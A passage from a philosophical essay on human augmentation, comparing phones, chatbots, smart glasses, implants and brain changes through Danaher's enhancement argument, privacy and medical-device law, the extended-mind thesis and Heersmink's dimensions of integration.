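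- A phone is replaceable. Someone whose hippocampus is destroyed may never form a new long-term memory.
- Memory in the brain shapes conscious experience much more deeply than a stored note does.

The critics take these as reasons to leave the brain alone. Danaher replies that if the brain's own systems are so valuable, improving them is more valuable too.

The rest of Danaher's argument is political. In a liberal democracy people are moral equals, so a government needs a justification for coercing them. Danaher thinks good results are part of that justification, but that people must also be able to understand public decisions and take part in them. If legislators wore bracelets that shocked them into voting the right way, the laws might improve, but the legislators would understand them no better. A drug that made legislators more sensitive to injustice, or helped a juror concentrate on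 the evidence, could improve their understanding as well as the result.

He thinks external enhancers tend to do the reverse. They rely on algorithms that few people can interpret, so users know what to do without knowing why. Users then grow complacent, and their moral abilities weaken from lack of practice.

Danaher considers a counterexample in Peter Singer's books, where Singer urges readers to give more to charity. A book is as external as an app, yet reading Singer exercises a person's moral reasoning. Danaher accepts that a digital assistant that worked like this would be unobjectionable, but he doesn't expect many to, because much of their appeal is that they save people from having to think. He was writing about recommendation apps, before ChatGPT existed. A language model can give its user a verdict, or it can spend an hour presenting arguments against her view and answering her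 objections. Danaher's worry applies much more to the first use than to the second, though both involve the same external device.

The internal side of Danaher's comparison also has weaknesses. He assumes for the sake of argument that the enhancers work, so the case for sensitive legislators rests on drugs that nobody has shown to have this effect. An internal enhancer can also bypass understanding. Savulescu and Persson imagine a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and, when someone is about to commit murder, changes that person's mind without their noticing. Danaher admits that this is a strong challenge and limits his argument to internal enhancers whose control stays reasonably close to the person, which excludes the God Machine.

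Being inside the skull also isn't enough to make an enhancement "internal" in Danaher's sense. An implant that relayed moral advice from a language model would most likely count as external under his definitions, because it would not improve the brain's own moral reasoning. His argument gives a reason to prefer a brain that reasons better to advice from a phone, but no reason to prefer getting that advice through an implant.

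### Phones in court

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered whether police could search the phone of someone they had arrested. The Court joked that phones had become so pervasive that a visitor from Mars might think them "an important feature of human anatomy". It held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone's data.

The remark did not make the phone a body part in law, and that status might not have helped its owner. Police can normally search an arrested person, including her pockets, without a warrant. The phone got more protection than the pockets because it can reveal so much about its owner's life.

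The US Supreme Court repeated the remark twelve years later in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). By then 91% of Americans owned a smartphone, up from 56% in 2013. Police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of it. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. The Court held that acquiring these records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

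Google kept the records in *Chatrie* on its own servers, not in the owner's body or on his phone. The Court compared them to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own wherever a company stores them. The Court did not list conversations with a language model, but they seem a natural candidate for the same treatment. On this reasoning, privacy depends on whether something is part of a person's life rather than whether it is inside the body. This is closer to how people use phones than the bodily definition is.

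### Medical devices without a medical purpose

The body matters more in safety law. In the United States, a product can be a medical device if its maker intends it to treat a disease or to affect the structure or any function of the body. No medical purpose is required, so the rule can cover a headset that sends current through the skull to help healthy people concentrate. The Food and Drug Administration's policy of leaving many low-risk wellness products alone doesn't extend to implants. A similar rule for drugs has an exception for food, so a café can sell coffee to people who want to stay awake.

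The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices applies to products with a medical purpose, but it also lists products without one that must meet the same rules. These include contact lenses, liposuction equipment, and equipment that stimulates the brain with electric currents or magnetic fields sent through the skull. In 2022 the European Commission put this brain-stimulation equipment in the highest risk class, even though the user can take it off.

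Both systems regulate a product by what it does to the body, and only partly by where it is. A stimulating headset is worn outside the skin but is strictly regulated because its current reaches the brain. A headset that only records brain activity is not on the EU's list. A relay implant for healthy adults would be a harder case for Europe because it would have no medical purpose, especially if it only read signals and did not stimulate anything. A language model on a phone falls outside these rules unless its maker offers it for something like diagnosis.

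Regulators also have difficulty singling out enhancement, because the same product can often serve as therapy too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, developers of even the strangest enhancements will almost always be able to point to a therapeutic use that justifies research and sale. A company that wanted to sell relay implants to office workers could begin by selling the same device to paralysed patients.

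### Neural data

The newest laws concern the information a device can get from the nervous system. In November 2025 UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard in the field. It is not legally binding, but UNESCO asks governments, research organisations and companies to take its provisions into account from a product's design to its disposal, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

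The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) describes neurotechnologies as devices and systems that can measure, analyse or influence the human nervous system. This includes headbands as well as implants, so here too a device does not have to be inside the body. Taken literally, the description also includes phones, because everything a person reads or hears influences their nervous system. To exclude phones, "influence" has to mean something more direct than the effect of a text message. The bodily definition needed the same qualification to exclude teachers.

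American law on neural data comes mostly from the states. Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont had passed laws by the summer of 2026 (Pluribus News, *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*). Delaware became the sixth state when its governor signed a bill on 2 September (Governor of Delaware, *Legislative Advisories #57*, 2026). That law adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data from January 2027 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law*, 2026).

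The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. The main federal health privacy law covers data from medical settings, but most consumer devices collect data elsewhere, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* that companies, legislators and unions in California were still contesting in August 2026 how employers and others could use data from brain sensors.

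States define neural data differently. California's law covers measurements of the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and of the peripheral nerves in the rest of the body. It gives consumers the right to limit how businesses use the data, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Connecticut's law covers only the central nervous system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, so data from a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm could count as neural data in California but not in Connecticut. Colorado includes neural data in a broader class of biological data, which it protects only when someone uses it or intends to use it to identify people, according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*.

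The most difficult question is how to treat inferences about a person's mental state. A company can guess that someone is anxious from her brain waves, or from how she types and what she asks a chatbot. California's definition of neural data excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some bills in other states would include information derived from behaviour, while others would leave it out. Most of the state laws simply add neural data to an existing list of sensitive data. Solove (2026) examines these laws in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* and argues that protecting neural data is not enough.

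He has a point. Suppose two people in California ask a language model the same embarrassing medical question, one by typing and the other through an implant that reads her brain signals. Only the implant's recordings are neural data, though the company may learn exactly the same thing from the typed question.

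## Augmentation as an extension of the mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that something outside the body can be part of a person's mind. A typed question and one sent through an implant differ only in how the words leave the person's head, and on the extended-mind definition that difference need not matter.

### Turning a shape in Tetris

In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall down the screen and the player fits them into gaps. She can turn a shape in her imagination to see whether it will fit, or press a button that turns it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button, including 200 to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits.

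Suppose a future player has an implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call this part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why the button should be any different, since it does the same computation. Pointing out that the button is outside her skull doesn't answer them, because the dispute is about whether that matters.

Under what philosophers call the parity principle, part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does something that people would readily accept as thinking had it happened in the head. The person and the object form what Clark and Chalmers call a coupled system, in which each affects the other. The person does worse if she loses the object, just as she would if she lost part of her brain.

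One objection is that people always have their brains with them but leave calculators at home. Clark and Chalmers partly accept this, but they think what matters is whether a resource is generally available when its owner needs it. Brains aren't always reliable either, for example when their owners are asleep or drunk. Lin and colleagues used constant access to distinguish the Google chip from the phone, whereas Clark and Chalmers use much the same idea to count the phone as part of the mind.

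### Otto's notebook

Beliefs are a harder case than turning shapes, because people have beliefs even when they aren't using them. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street too.

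Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked in his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Saying that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook would add an extra step to every explanation of what he does, and nobody adds such a step for Inga by explaining her walk to the museum through her beliefs about her memory.

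"The Extended Mind" adds a twin who is identical to Otto inside the skin but once wrote down 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street. If the two men have different beliefs, the difference can't be in their heads.

Clark and Chalmers argue that none of the obvious differences between Otto and Inga is deep. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep. Looking something up is slower than remembering it, but a woman with an unusually slow memory would still have beliefs. Otto has to see the words on the page, but the Terminator in the film also recalls information as text across his field of vision, and it would be strange to deny him beliefs for that reason.

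They then pick out four features that make Otto's case so clear:

1. Constant use. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. Easy access. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement. He accepts what he reads as soon as he reads it.
4. Past endorsement. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

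Clark and Chalmers doubt that the fourth feature is necessary, because people may be able to acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception. The other three matter more. As a case loses these features, calling it a belief gradually becomes less natural, so there may be no sharp line around what counts as a belief. Clark and Chalmers don't claim that conscious experience extends into notebooks.

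### From a bigger mind to a better one

Clark and Chalmers wrote about where the mind is and said little about improving it. Neil Levy, whom Danaher was answering, connected the two topics in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*. He argued that if minds extend beyond skulls, changing a brain can't be especially problematic just because the change is internal.

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, improving the notebook can improve his mind. Adding an index would improve his memory in the same sense that a drug might improve Inga's. The distinction between internal and external enhancement then matters much less, because both changes are internal to a mind.

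Improving one part of an extended mind doesn't always improve the whole, though. If Otto's notebook had ten times as many entries, he might still be searching it when the museum closed. The extended-mind definition therefore still needs a measure of how well the person does.

Treating a device as part of the mind also changes what tests of ability measure. If the traveller's phone is part of her mind, testing how well she translates without it is like testing Inga after a blow to the head, and a low score shows only what she can do when injured.

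DeMarco and Ford (2014), in *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, reject the version of Levy's moral principle that relies on minds literally extending into notebooks and electronic devices. Levy later defended the claim that, when a mind is changed, only the effect on the person matters morally, not the means. Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities and so leave her with less control over the result. A pill, for example, can change someone's mood without giving her a reason she could reject.

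The moral dispute, which Danaher also joined, does not need to be settled here. Someone can think that pills call for more caution than notebooks and still accept that a better notebook improves Otto's mind. But the claim about Otto assumes that the notebook is part of his mind, which many philosophers deny.

### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark suggests that they may want to refute supporters of the extended mind, or "perhaps merely to terminally embarrass" them.

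A serious objection is that Clark confuses being connected to something with being part of it. Nerve cells connect to muscles and make them contract, but the nerve cells aren't part of the muscles. By the same reasoning, Otto's constant use of his notebook doesn't make the notebook part of his memory.

That would be a good objection if the argument relied only on connection, but Adams and Maher (a different Adams) deny that it does in *Cognitive Spread*. The parity principle is about what job the object does. Otto depends on his shoes every day too, but they don't store the museum's location, so the argument doesn't require counting them as part of his memory. The joke also proves less than it seems to, because a single nerve cell doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either.

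Adams and Aizawa are right to ask what makes a process count as thinking. They admit that psychology has no established answer, and they offer two suggestions.

Adams and Aizawa argue that thinking has to involve what they call non-derived content, which is meaning that doesn't depend on convention. A thought about a dog has it, but the written word "dog" means dog only because English speakers use it that way. The same is true of the words in Otto's notebook. Clark's counterexample is a person who pictures two overlapping circles to solve a problem about sets. The overlap means what it does by convention, yet picturing it is surely thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention explains the meaning of circles on paper, and that a mental image of them may get its meaning in some other way. This is a fair reply, but they still need to explain what that way is.

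Adams and Aizawa also suggest that brains process information by different principles from gadgets. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, while a notebook keeps every line equally well. As evidence, they point out that brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, which the DVD players and mobile phones on their list could not do. AI systems can now do all of these things, so those examples no longer support the claim. Machines may still do them very differently from brains, but showing this now requires comparing how each works.

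Language models also bear on the question of borrowed meaning. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey several philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue that language models meet key requirements. If they are right, a model may satisfy a condition that the notebook fails. That wouldn't necessarily make the model part of the user's mind, because a system with representations of its own might be a second mind she is talking to.

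### Parts and aids

The philosopher Wheeler uses a jigsaw puzzle to separate two views of how thinking relates to objects. A person doing the puzzle relies on picking up pieces and turning them to see whether they fit. On the embedded view, her thinking depends on the pieces but does not include them. On the extended view, the pieces are part of her thinking in the same basic sense as her active nerve cells are.

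Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues for the embedded view as the more conservative reading of the same evidence. On this view, Otto's mind stays inside his head, and the notebook is a tool he uses very well. The embedded and extended views both predict that he will find the museum with the notebook and get lost without it, so it is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between them. Clark and Chalmers say their description is simpler because it leaves out the step of consulting the notebook. Defenders of the embedded view can reply that this step is real, since Otto does stop and read.

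If Rupert is right, the extended-mind definition applies to nothing outside the body. Notebooks and phones would improve performance but not the mind, which only changes to the brain would improve.

Rupert also raises a problem that philosophers call cognitive bloat. If information counts as a belief whenever someone can easily look it up and would accept it, then anyone with a phone already believes most of what is in an encyclopedia she has never opened. The past-endorsement condition blocks this result, because she never accepted those facts before. But Rupert thinks the condition also weakens the case for treating the notebook as part of Otto's mind. If the notebook entry is Otto's belief because he once consciously accepted it, then the important event took place inside his head, and the notebook looks like an aid again. If Clark and Chalmers drop the condition, they again have to count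 the unread encyclopedia's contents among the phone owner's beliefs.

The other conditions do exclude some of the encyclopedia, because most people don't consult it before acting and don't trust everything online. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail on several counts unless a person was "unusually computer-reliant", good with the technology and trusting. Few people fit that description in 1998, but a great many do now that nearly every American has a smartphone, so the exception is a bigger problem than it was.

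### A phone

A phone stores information its owner put there and also lets her find other information. The conditions apply very differently to these two kinds of information.

She has never memorised her sister's phone number. She uses the one stored in her phone whenever she calls, which takes a second or two, and she doesn't wonder whether it is right. She typed it in herself, so she accepted it in the past. This meets all four conditions, so her contact list is about as good a candidate as Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers anticipated this when they said that certain computer files might qualify.

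Searching on a phone is a weaker candidate for an extension of the mind. A person usually has her phone and a working connection, but she has to choose among results, which involves some scrutiny. She also has not already accepted the information she finds. Someone who says "I don't know, let me look it up" is describing a gap in her beliefs, at least in ordinary speech.

Phone directions are an intermediate case. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* says Clark's view implies that there is nothing inherently wrong with relying on Google Maps, provided the directions are always available and rarely mistaken. A driver who turns left on the phone's instruction meets the first three conditions and fails only the fourth, which Clark and Chalmers themselves doubt.

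How it feels to use a phone can't settle whether the phone is part of the user's mind. Transformer reports that dozens of studies have found people mistaking the internet's knowledge for their own. A supporter of the extended mind might say these people are partly right, but they would still be wrong to expect to know the answers in an exam without a phone.

### A chat with a language model

Constant use depends on habit. A person with ChatGPT on her phone is like Otto only if she consults it nearly every time it is relevant, and most people answer plenty of questions without asking a model. Some programmers and students may come close to this in their own work.

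A language model is easy enough to access. The user has to put her question into words and wait a few seconds, but Otto, the man with memory loss in "The Extended Mind", also has to find the right page in his notebook. Losing the connection is no worse than Otto being without his notebook in the shower, as long as it happens rarely.

A chat with a language model has trouble meeting the condition of automatic endorsement, which requires the user to accept answers without checking them. Language models sometimes give wrong answers, and these are as fluent as the right ones, so a sensible user checks the answers that matter and fails the condition. A gullible user meets it, which is an uncomfortable result for a theory of how people improve their minds. Transformer mentions a study in which less educated people were more likely to trust AI blindly. They would be more likely to count as having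 extended minds for that reason alone.

Nearly everything new that the model writes fails the test of past endorsement. It would also be odd to say that the user already believed the model's answer, since the model composes it when she asks and might word it differently or even contradict it the next time. Otto's address, by contrast, was in his notebook before he looked, so it makes sense to say he already believed it.

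There are several ways to defend the chat as an extension of the mind. Human memory makes mistakes too, and people sometimes check it, as when someone who remembers packing her passport looks in the bag anyway. As Adams and Aizawa restate it, Clark's condition requires only that a person accept the information "more or less automatically" and trust it about as much as a clear memory. If a model is reliable enough on some subject, a sensible user can stop checking its answers on that subject. She might trust it to translate menus but not to work out the dose of a medicine. Clark and Chalmers allow for this kind of limited trust between people, such as a regular customer's trust in a waiter who knows his favourite meals.

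The Tetris example offers a better defence. The player who presses the button looks at the turned shape and judges whether it fits, rather than accepting it automatically, and her judging is part of the same process. Someone drafting a difficult letter with a model may work in the same way, asking for a version, rejecting half of it, and seeing from the other half what she wanted to say. Her checking doesn't count against treating this as extended thinking, because a writer working alone also reads her drafts and throws some away. The four conditions are a test for stored beliefs, and a chat seems a much better candidate for an extended process of thinking than for an extended store of beliefs. However, the more of the thinking the model does, the less clearly it is the user's own.

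Gullible users are less of a problem for the extended mind thesis if extending a mind and improving it are separate questions. Otto's twin has an extended memory, but it leads him to the wrong street. Similarly, a woman who believes everything a chatbot tells her might have extended her mind and made it worse. She is augmented only if she also does better than she did before.

### Digital Andy

Clark remains optimistic. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people see the threats and promises of AI. In a passage Transformer quotes, he says that the brain "is unconcerned about where and how things get done". This is a reason to expect people to make language models part of their thinking, but it doesn't show that any particular user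 has done so.

Transformer disagrees with him about chatbots. It argues that old-fashioned searching follows the user's own train of thought, whereas a chatbot presents itself as "an oracle you consult". That description suits someone who asks one question and copies the answer, but it fits the letter-writer less well.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model could have an extended mind of its own. They built a system called Digital Andy from 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words in all, which they divided into short passages and stored in a database outside the model. An app finds the passages closest in meaning to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then answers in the role of Clark. When asked "Who is Otto?", the model correctly described the man with the notebook, whereas without the passages or the role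 it commented on the Germanic origins of the name.

The comparison with Otto is imperfect because the model had evidently learned much of Clark's philosophy in training, whereas Otto doesn't remember what is in his notebook. The model answered some questions nearly as well when the researchers told it to play Clark but gave it no passages. Smart and colleagues imagine an Inga who looks up the museum's address in a notebook although she could have remembered it. They conclude that her memory of the address doesn't matter as long as the notebook guides what she does. By the same reasoning, the mind of a woman who speaks Mongolian but lets a model translate her letters could extend into the model without her gaining any new ability.

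They take a different problem more seriously. Otto opens his own notebook, but the app fetches passages for Digital Andy, so one could just as well treat the model as part of the app's thinking as the reverse. For this reason they conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, though the three note in a footnote that they disagree about how much the problem matters. It doesn't arise for newer models that initiate searches themselves.

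Applied to people, this test favours the chat, since the user starts each exchange and receives the answer. An earbud that offers advice unasked is more like the app. Smart and colleagues leave some room for it, because they think a helper who watched Otto and anticipated what he needed to know might still count as part of Otto's mind. The agent that works alone for a day does worst. Its owner starts the process, but for the next eight hours the agent runs the searches and uses the results, so if the search engine extends anyone's mind, it extends the agent's.

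### A word in the middle of a sentence

*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) uses a conversation between two people to describe what happens when a machine supplies a word. A man at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but he can't find the word to criticize Deleuze's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse." He agrees that the writing is too abstruse and carries on. The opinion is still his, although she supplied the word.

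They think the usual conditions for an extended mind assume that the outside object contributes nothing of its own. When someone uses a notebook smoothly and trusts it, that is a good sign that they are in control, because nobody else is directing what they do. Pérez-Verdugo gives the contrasting example of a smart tennis racket that anticipates a player's movements and adjusts them, while the stroke still feels entirely natural to her. So even a user who meets the condition of automatic endorsement may be guided by someone else without noticing.

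Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo instead propose "midtention", which lies between intention and extension. It occurs when a system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, and she still feels to some degree that she is the author. The contributions have to appear within the work, like a suggested word in a sentence or a completed line in a program. Ordinary ChatGPT use doesn't qualify, because sending a prompt and getting back a finished paragraph is something like a conversation between co-authors who write separate sections and then revise each other's.

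This explains why autocomplete can feel more like part of one's own thinking than a far more impressive chatbot does. The letter-writer could move from one kind of use to the other within an hour, if the model drafted her opening and then finished her sentences as she wrote. The sense of authorship is the weak point, because a person can feel in charge when she isn't, as the racket shows. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that feeling like the author doesn't guarantee that the result is authentically one's own.

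### Whose purposes the device serves

Otto's notebook has no business model. Some of the strongest recent criticism of extended-mind thinking starts from the fact that most digital devices do.

Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that language models are becoming part of human agency, and are neither artificial persons nor mere instruments. But he takes several critics seriously. Aagaard criticizes a "dogma of harmony", the assumption that people and their devices work well together, because devices also distract people and let their skills decay. Slaby describes "mind invasion", in which companies and institutions shape people's feelings and habits from outside. Haraldsen adds that many digital systems serve commercial interests that can differ from their users' interests.

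A device could still be part of a mind despite these criticisms, since brains also contain bad habits that other people put there. But the critics do show that being part of a mind doesn't guarantee being good for it. In an example from Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, a diner is hesitating over the wine list when her smart glasses quietly suggest a white wine that suits the fish and the hot day. She orders it. She might well have chosen it herself, but two other wines would have done just as well, and the producer of this one has paid to have it recommended.

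Diržytė (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Enhancement of Human Cognition*, is more cautious than Clark for a different reason. She thinks language models can presumably improve human thinking, but only under strict conditions, including that their present limitations are addressed, and even this still has to be tested in experiments. Even if philosophers can work out where a mind might extend, experiments are needed to find out whether a person thinks better as a result.

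### Models that remember their users

A chatbot that keeps facts from earlier conversations is closer to Otto's notebook than one with no memory. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her nephew is allergic to nuts and, months later, asks it for a birthday cake recipe. It gives her one without almonds. She accepted the fact about the allergy when she told the chatbot, and the chatbot has it for that reason, so even the past-endorsement condition is met. The recipe doesn't meet that condition because it is new to her, and she may want to check details such as the oven temperature.

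Such a memory can still fail her in ways that a notebook wouldn't. One way to build it is to have software search stored text for relevant passages, as Digital Andy does. When Smart and colleagues asked about Clark's cat, Lolo, the system answered correctly if it searched by paragraph. If it searched by longer sections, it failed to recognise that Clark had a cat, although the fact was in the database. People forget things in a similar way, but they often feel that there is something they ought to remember, whereas a chatbot may give its user a confident answer that leaves out the allergy.

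Personalisation goes further, because it affects how the model writes as well as the information it uses. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a scale of how much a system might take into account, from only the last word typed, to the whole text, to related documents, to everything its user has ever read and written. Near the top of the scale, a suggested word is more likely to be the one the user would have chosen. That makes automatic acceptance more reasonable and seems to bring the model closer to being part of the user.

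But Otto writes his own notebook, while a company does most of the personalising of a language model. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that the same system could be tuned both to its user's habits and to its developer's interests, and the user might be unable to tell the two apart. The difference becomes harder to notice as the system gets better at imitating her.

The company can also change the model overnight. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. They say that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If a model were part of its user's mind, an update that changed the opinions it expresses, or a cancelled subscription that deleted its memory, would be that sort of interference. Few chatbot users would describe an update that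 way, which suggests that most don't yet regard the model as part of themselves. Someone who had relied on one for years, as Otto relies on his notebook, might feel differently.

### The remaining cases

An ordinary notebook counts as part of a person's mind only if they use it roughly as Otto uses his, so a shopping list in a drawer does not count.

The agent does not count as an extension of its owner, at least while it works alone. Supporters can still describe what happened as Engelbart did, as the work of a larger system. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the extended mind, which belongs to one person, from distributed cognition, in which people and tools share a task. In the second sense, the woman and her agent can have compared the suppliers together, even if she did not think about most of the comparison.

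Smart glasses are easier to access than the chat and are probably used more constantly. Wearers may also endorse their suggestions more automatically, but for a bad reason, since nobody can check a whispered suggestion in the middle of a conversation.

A drug, gene edit or memory implant that improves how the brain itself works does not have to meet these conditions, because the brain already counts as part of the mind.

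Being under the skin does not help the relay implant count as part of its owner's mind. It has to meet the same conditions as the same language model on a phone, and its owner would have to consult it constantly and trust it. She might trust it too easily, though. If the answers appeared as text across her vision, she would at least know where they came from, but if they felt like her own memories, she would have no reason to check them. The implant would then meet the trust condition, which is the hardest one for a chat to meet, even though it is sometimes wrong.

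## Degrees of closeness between person and device

A relay implant and a chat on a phone can use the same language model, so they may seem to differ only in degree. The inventor Kurzweil (2007) described technology as steadily getting closer to people. He said that they already carried it in their pockets, that he was working on putting it into their clothing, and that it was beginning to enter their bodies and brains. Bostrom and Sandberg likewise discuss wearable computers and then proposals for "even tighter interfaces". If phones and implants are two points on one scale, it seems arbitrary to say that only the implant augments anyone.

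### The continuity argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Moving a device slightly closer to the brain never turns a mere tool into an augmentation.
2. A series of such moves leads from a phone to smart glasses, from the glasses to a contact lens with a display, and from the lens to an implant.
3. So if the phone is a mere tool, the implant is one too, and nothing important separates them.

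The argument works equally well in reverse. Most people would call the implant an augmentation, and if no small move away from the brain changes that, the phone is an augmentation too. Someone who denies that the phone is an augmentation can use the same reasoning to deny that the implant is one. At most, the argument shows that the two belong in the same category, not whether that category is augmentation.

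Lin and Allhoff (2008), in *Against Unrestricted Human Enhancement*, reply to a similar argument by the writer Ramez Naam that scientists can't draw a clear line between healing and enhancing. They compare it to an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Taking away one grain always seems to leave a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Two things can differ even when there is no exact border between them. They say the same about tools, arguing that a baseball player on steroids is enhanced and someone cracking open a clam with a rock is not, even if nobody can say exactly where one category ends.

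This is a good reply to the claim that nothing separates the two ends, but it needs clear cases at both ends, such as steroids and rocks. The phone and the relay implant are the cases in dispute. Allhoff and colleagues, who also use the heap reply, admit that an implant with access to Google doesn't at first seem different in kind from a laptop with the same access. The reply also depends on knowing what changes along the scale. For a heap, it is the amount of sand, but someone who puts phones and implants on one scale has to say what there is more of at the implant end.

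### Large steps and small ones

The usual answer is closeness to the brain, but the steps are small only in centimetres.

Going from glasses to a contact lens is a small step, because the display moves by about a centimetre and the wearer reads it as before. The step from a phone to glasses is larger. Glasses with a camera and microphones can pick up what the wearer sees and hears, which someone with a phone in their pocket would have to describe.

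Moving from a lens to an implant brings two big changes: the owner needs surgery, and the device has to stimulate nerve cells directly because the information no longer comes through her senses. Either change can happen without the other. Allhoff and colleagues mention a proposed touch display that would sit under the skin and form images in special tattoo ink on the arm. It would require surgery, but its owner would still read it with her eyes. A headset that stimulates the brain through the skull acts on nerve cells without surgery.

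Hearing devices placed within a few centimetres of each other can work very differently. A hearing aid makes sounds louder and leaves the ear to process them, while a cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the ear and stimulates the hearing nerve. Buller (2013) observes that people still think of the implant in broadly the same way as a hearing aid, as a mere tool. Closeness can also mean how integrated a device is with its user, which is different from physical distance. Buller suggests that people may come to see such tools as parts of the body as the tools become more integrated into how a person experiences the world and acts in it.

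A highly invasive device can add little to a person's abilities. Bostrom and Sandberg describe a healthy volunteer who used an implant to control a robotic arm and to exchange simple signals with another implant. They add that people without disabilities could probably do essentially the same things more cheaply, safely and effectively with their eyes, fingers and voice.

### Heersmink's eight dimensions

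In *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (2014), the philosopher Richard Heersmink replaces the single scale with eight. Each describes the relation between a person and an object, so the same object can score differently with different people.

- Information flow is the direction in which information passes between them, and how far each exchange builds on the last.
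- Reliability is how dependably the person can get at the object when she needs it.
- Durability is how often she uses it and for how long.
- Trust is how readily she takes its information to be true.
- Ease of use, which Heersmink calls procedural transparency, is how little effort and attention it takes to operate.
- Intelligibility, or informational transparency, is how easily she understands what it presents.
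- Fit is how closely the object has adapted to her in particular.
- Change in the user is how much her own brain and skills alter because she uses it.

The higher an object scores on each dimension, the more closely it and the person work together. Clark and Chalmers offered their conditions as a test for whether a mind extends into an object. Heersmink instead calls his list a toolbox, and he refuses to rank the dimensions because he thinks concentrating on one or two would lead people to overlook the others.

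Even a single dimension can be hard to score. A paper diary needs no battery, but its entries are lost if it is stolen, while an online calendar survives the loss of the phone. Trust can depend on who else has access. Heersmink recalls an Australian commercial in which a parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home adds things he wants. People rarely have to worry about such additions to a list in their own handwriting.

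The dimensions can also work against each other. Using a map of a new city for long enough may change a person a great deal by teaching her the streets, and she may then stop needing the map.

### The seven cases, rated

Heersmink's framework is older than ChatGPT, but *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, also treats chatbots as cognitive artifacts, the kind of object that the dimensions describe. The ratings below are the author's illustration, not Heersmink's. Nobody has measured them, and a reasonable person could change several.

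The degree of closeness depends on the version of each case. The notebook here is a personal diary. The chat stores earlier conversations, and its user often argues with it. The glasses give unprompted advice. The relay implant works as designed and passes quick questions to a general model that stores nothing about the implant's owner. The changed brain comes from a lasting gene edit that improves memory.

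| Dimension | Notebook | Phone search | Chat | Agent | Smart glasses | Relay implant | Changed brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information flow | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Reliability | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Durability | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Trust | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
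| Ease of use | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Intelligibility | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Fit | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change in the user | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High |

The table doesn't suit the changed brain well, because a better memory isn't an object that its owner uses. Its high ratings mostly describe how any healthy memory works. The exception is durability, since a pill with the same effect would score low. Fit is high because the memories would be her own, even if the edit were the same for everyone. Heersmink is also interested in changes that come from using something, while this change comes before any use.

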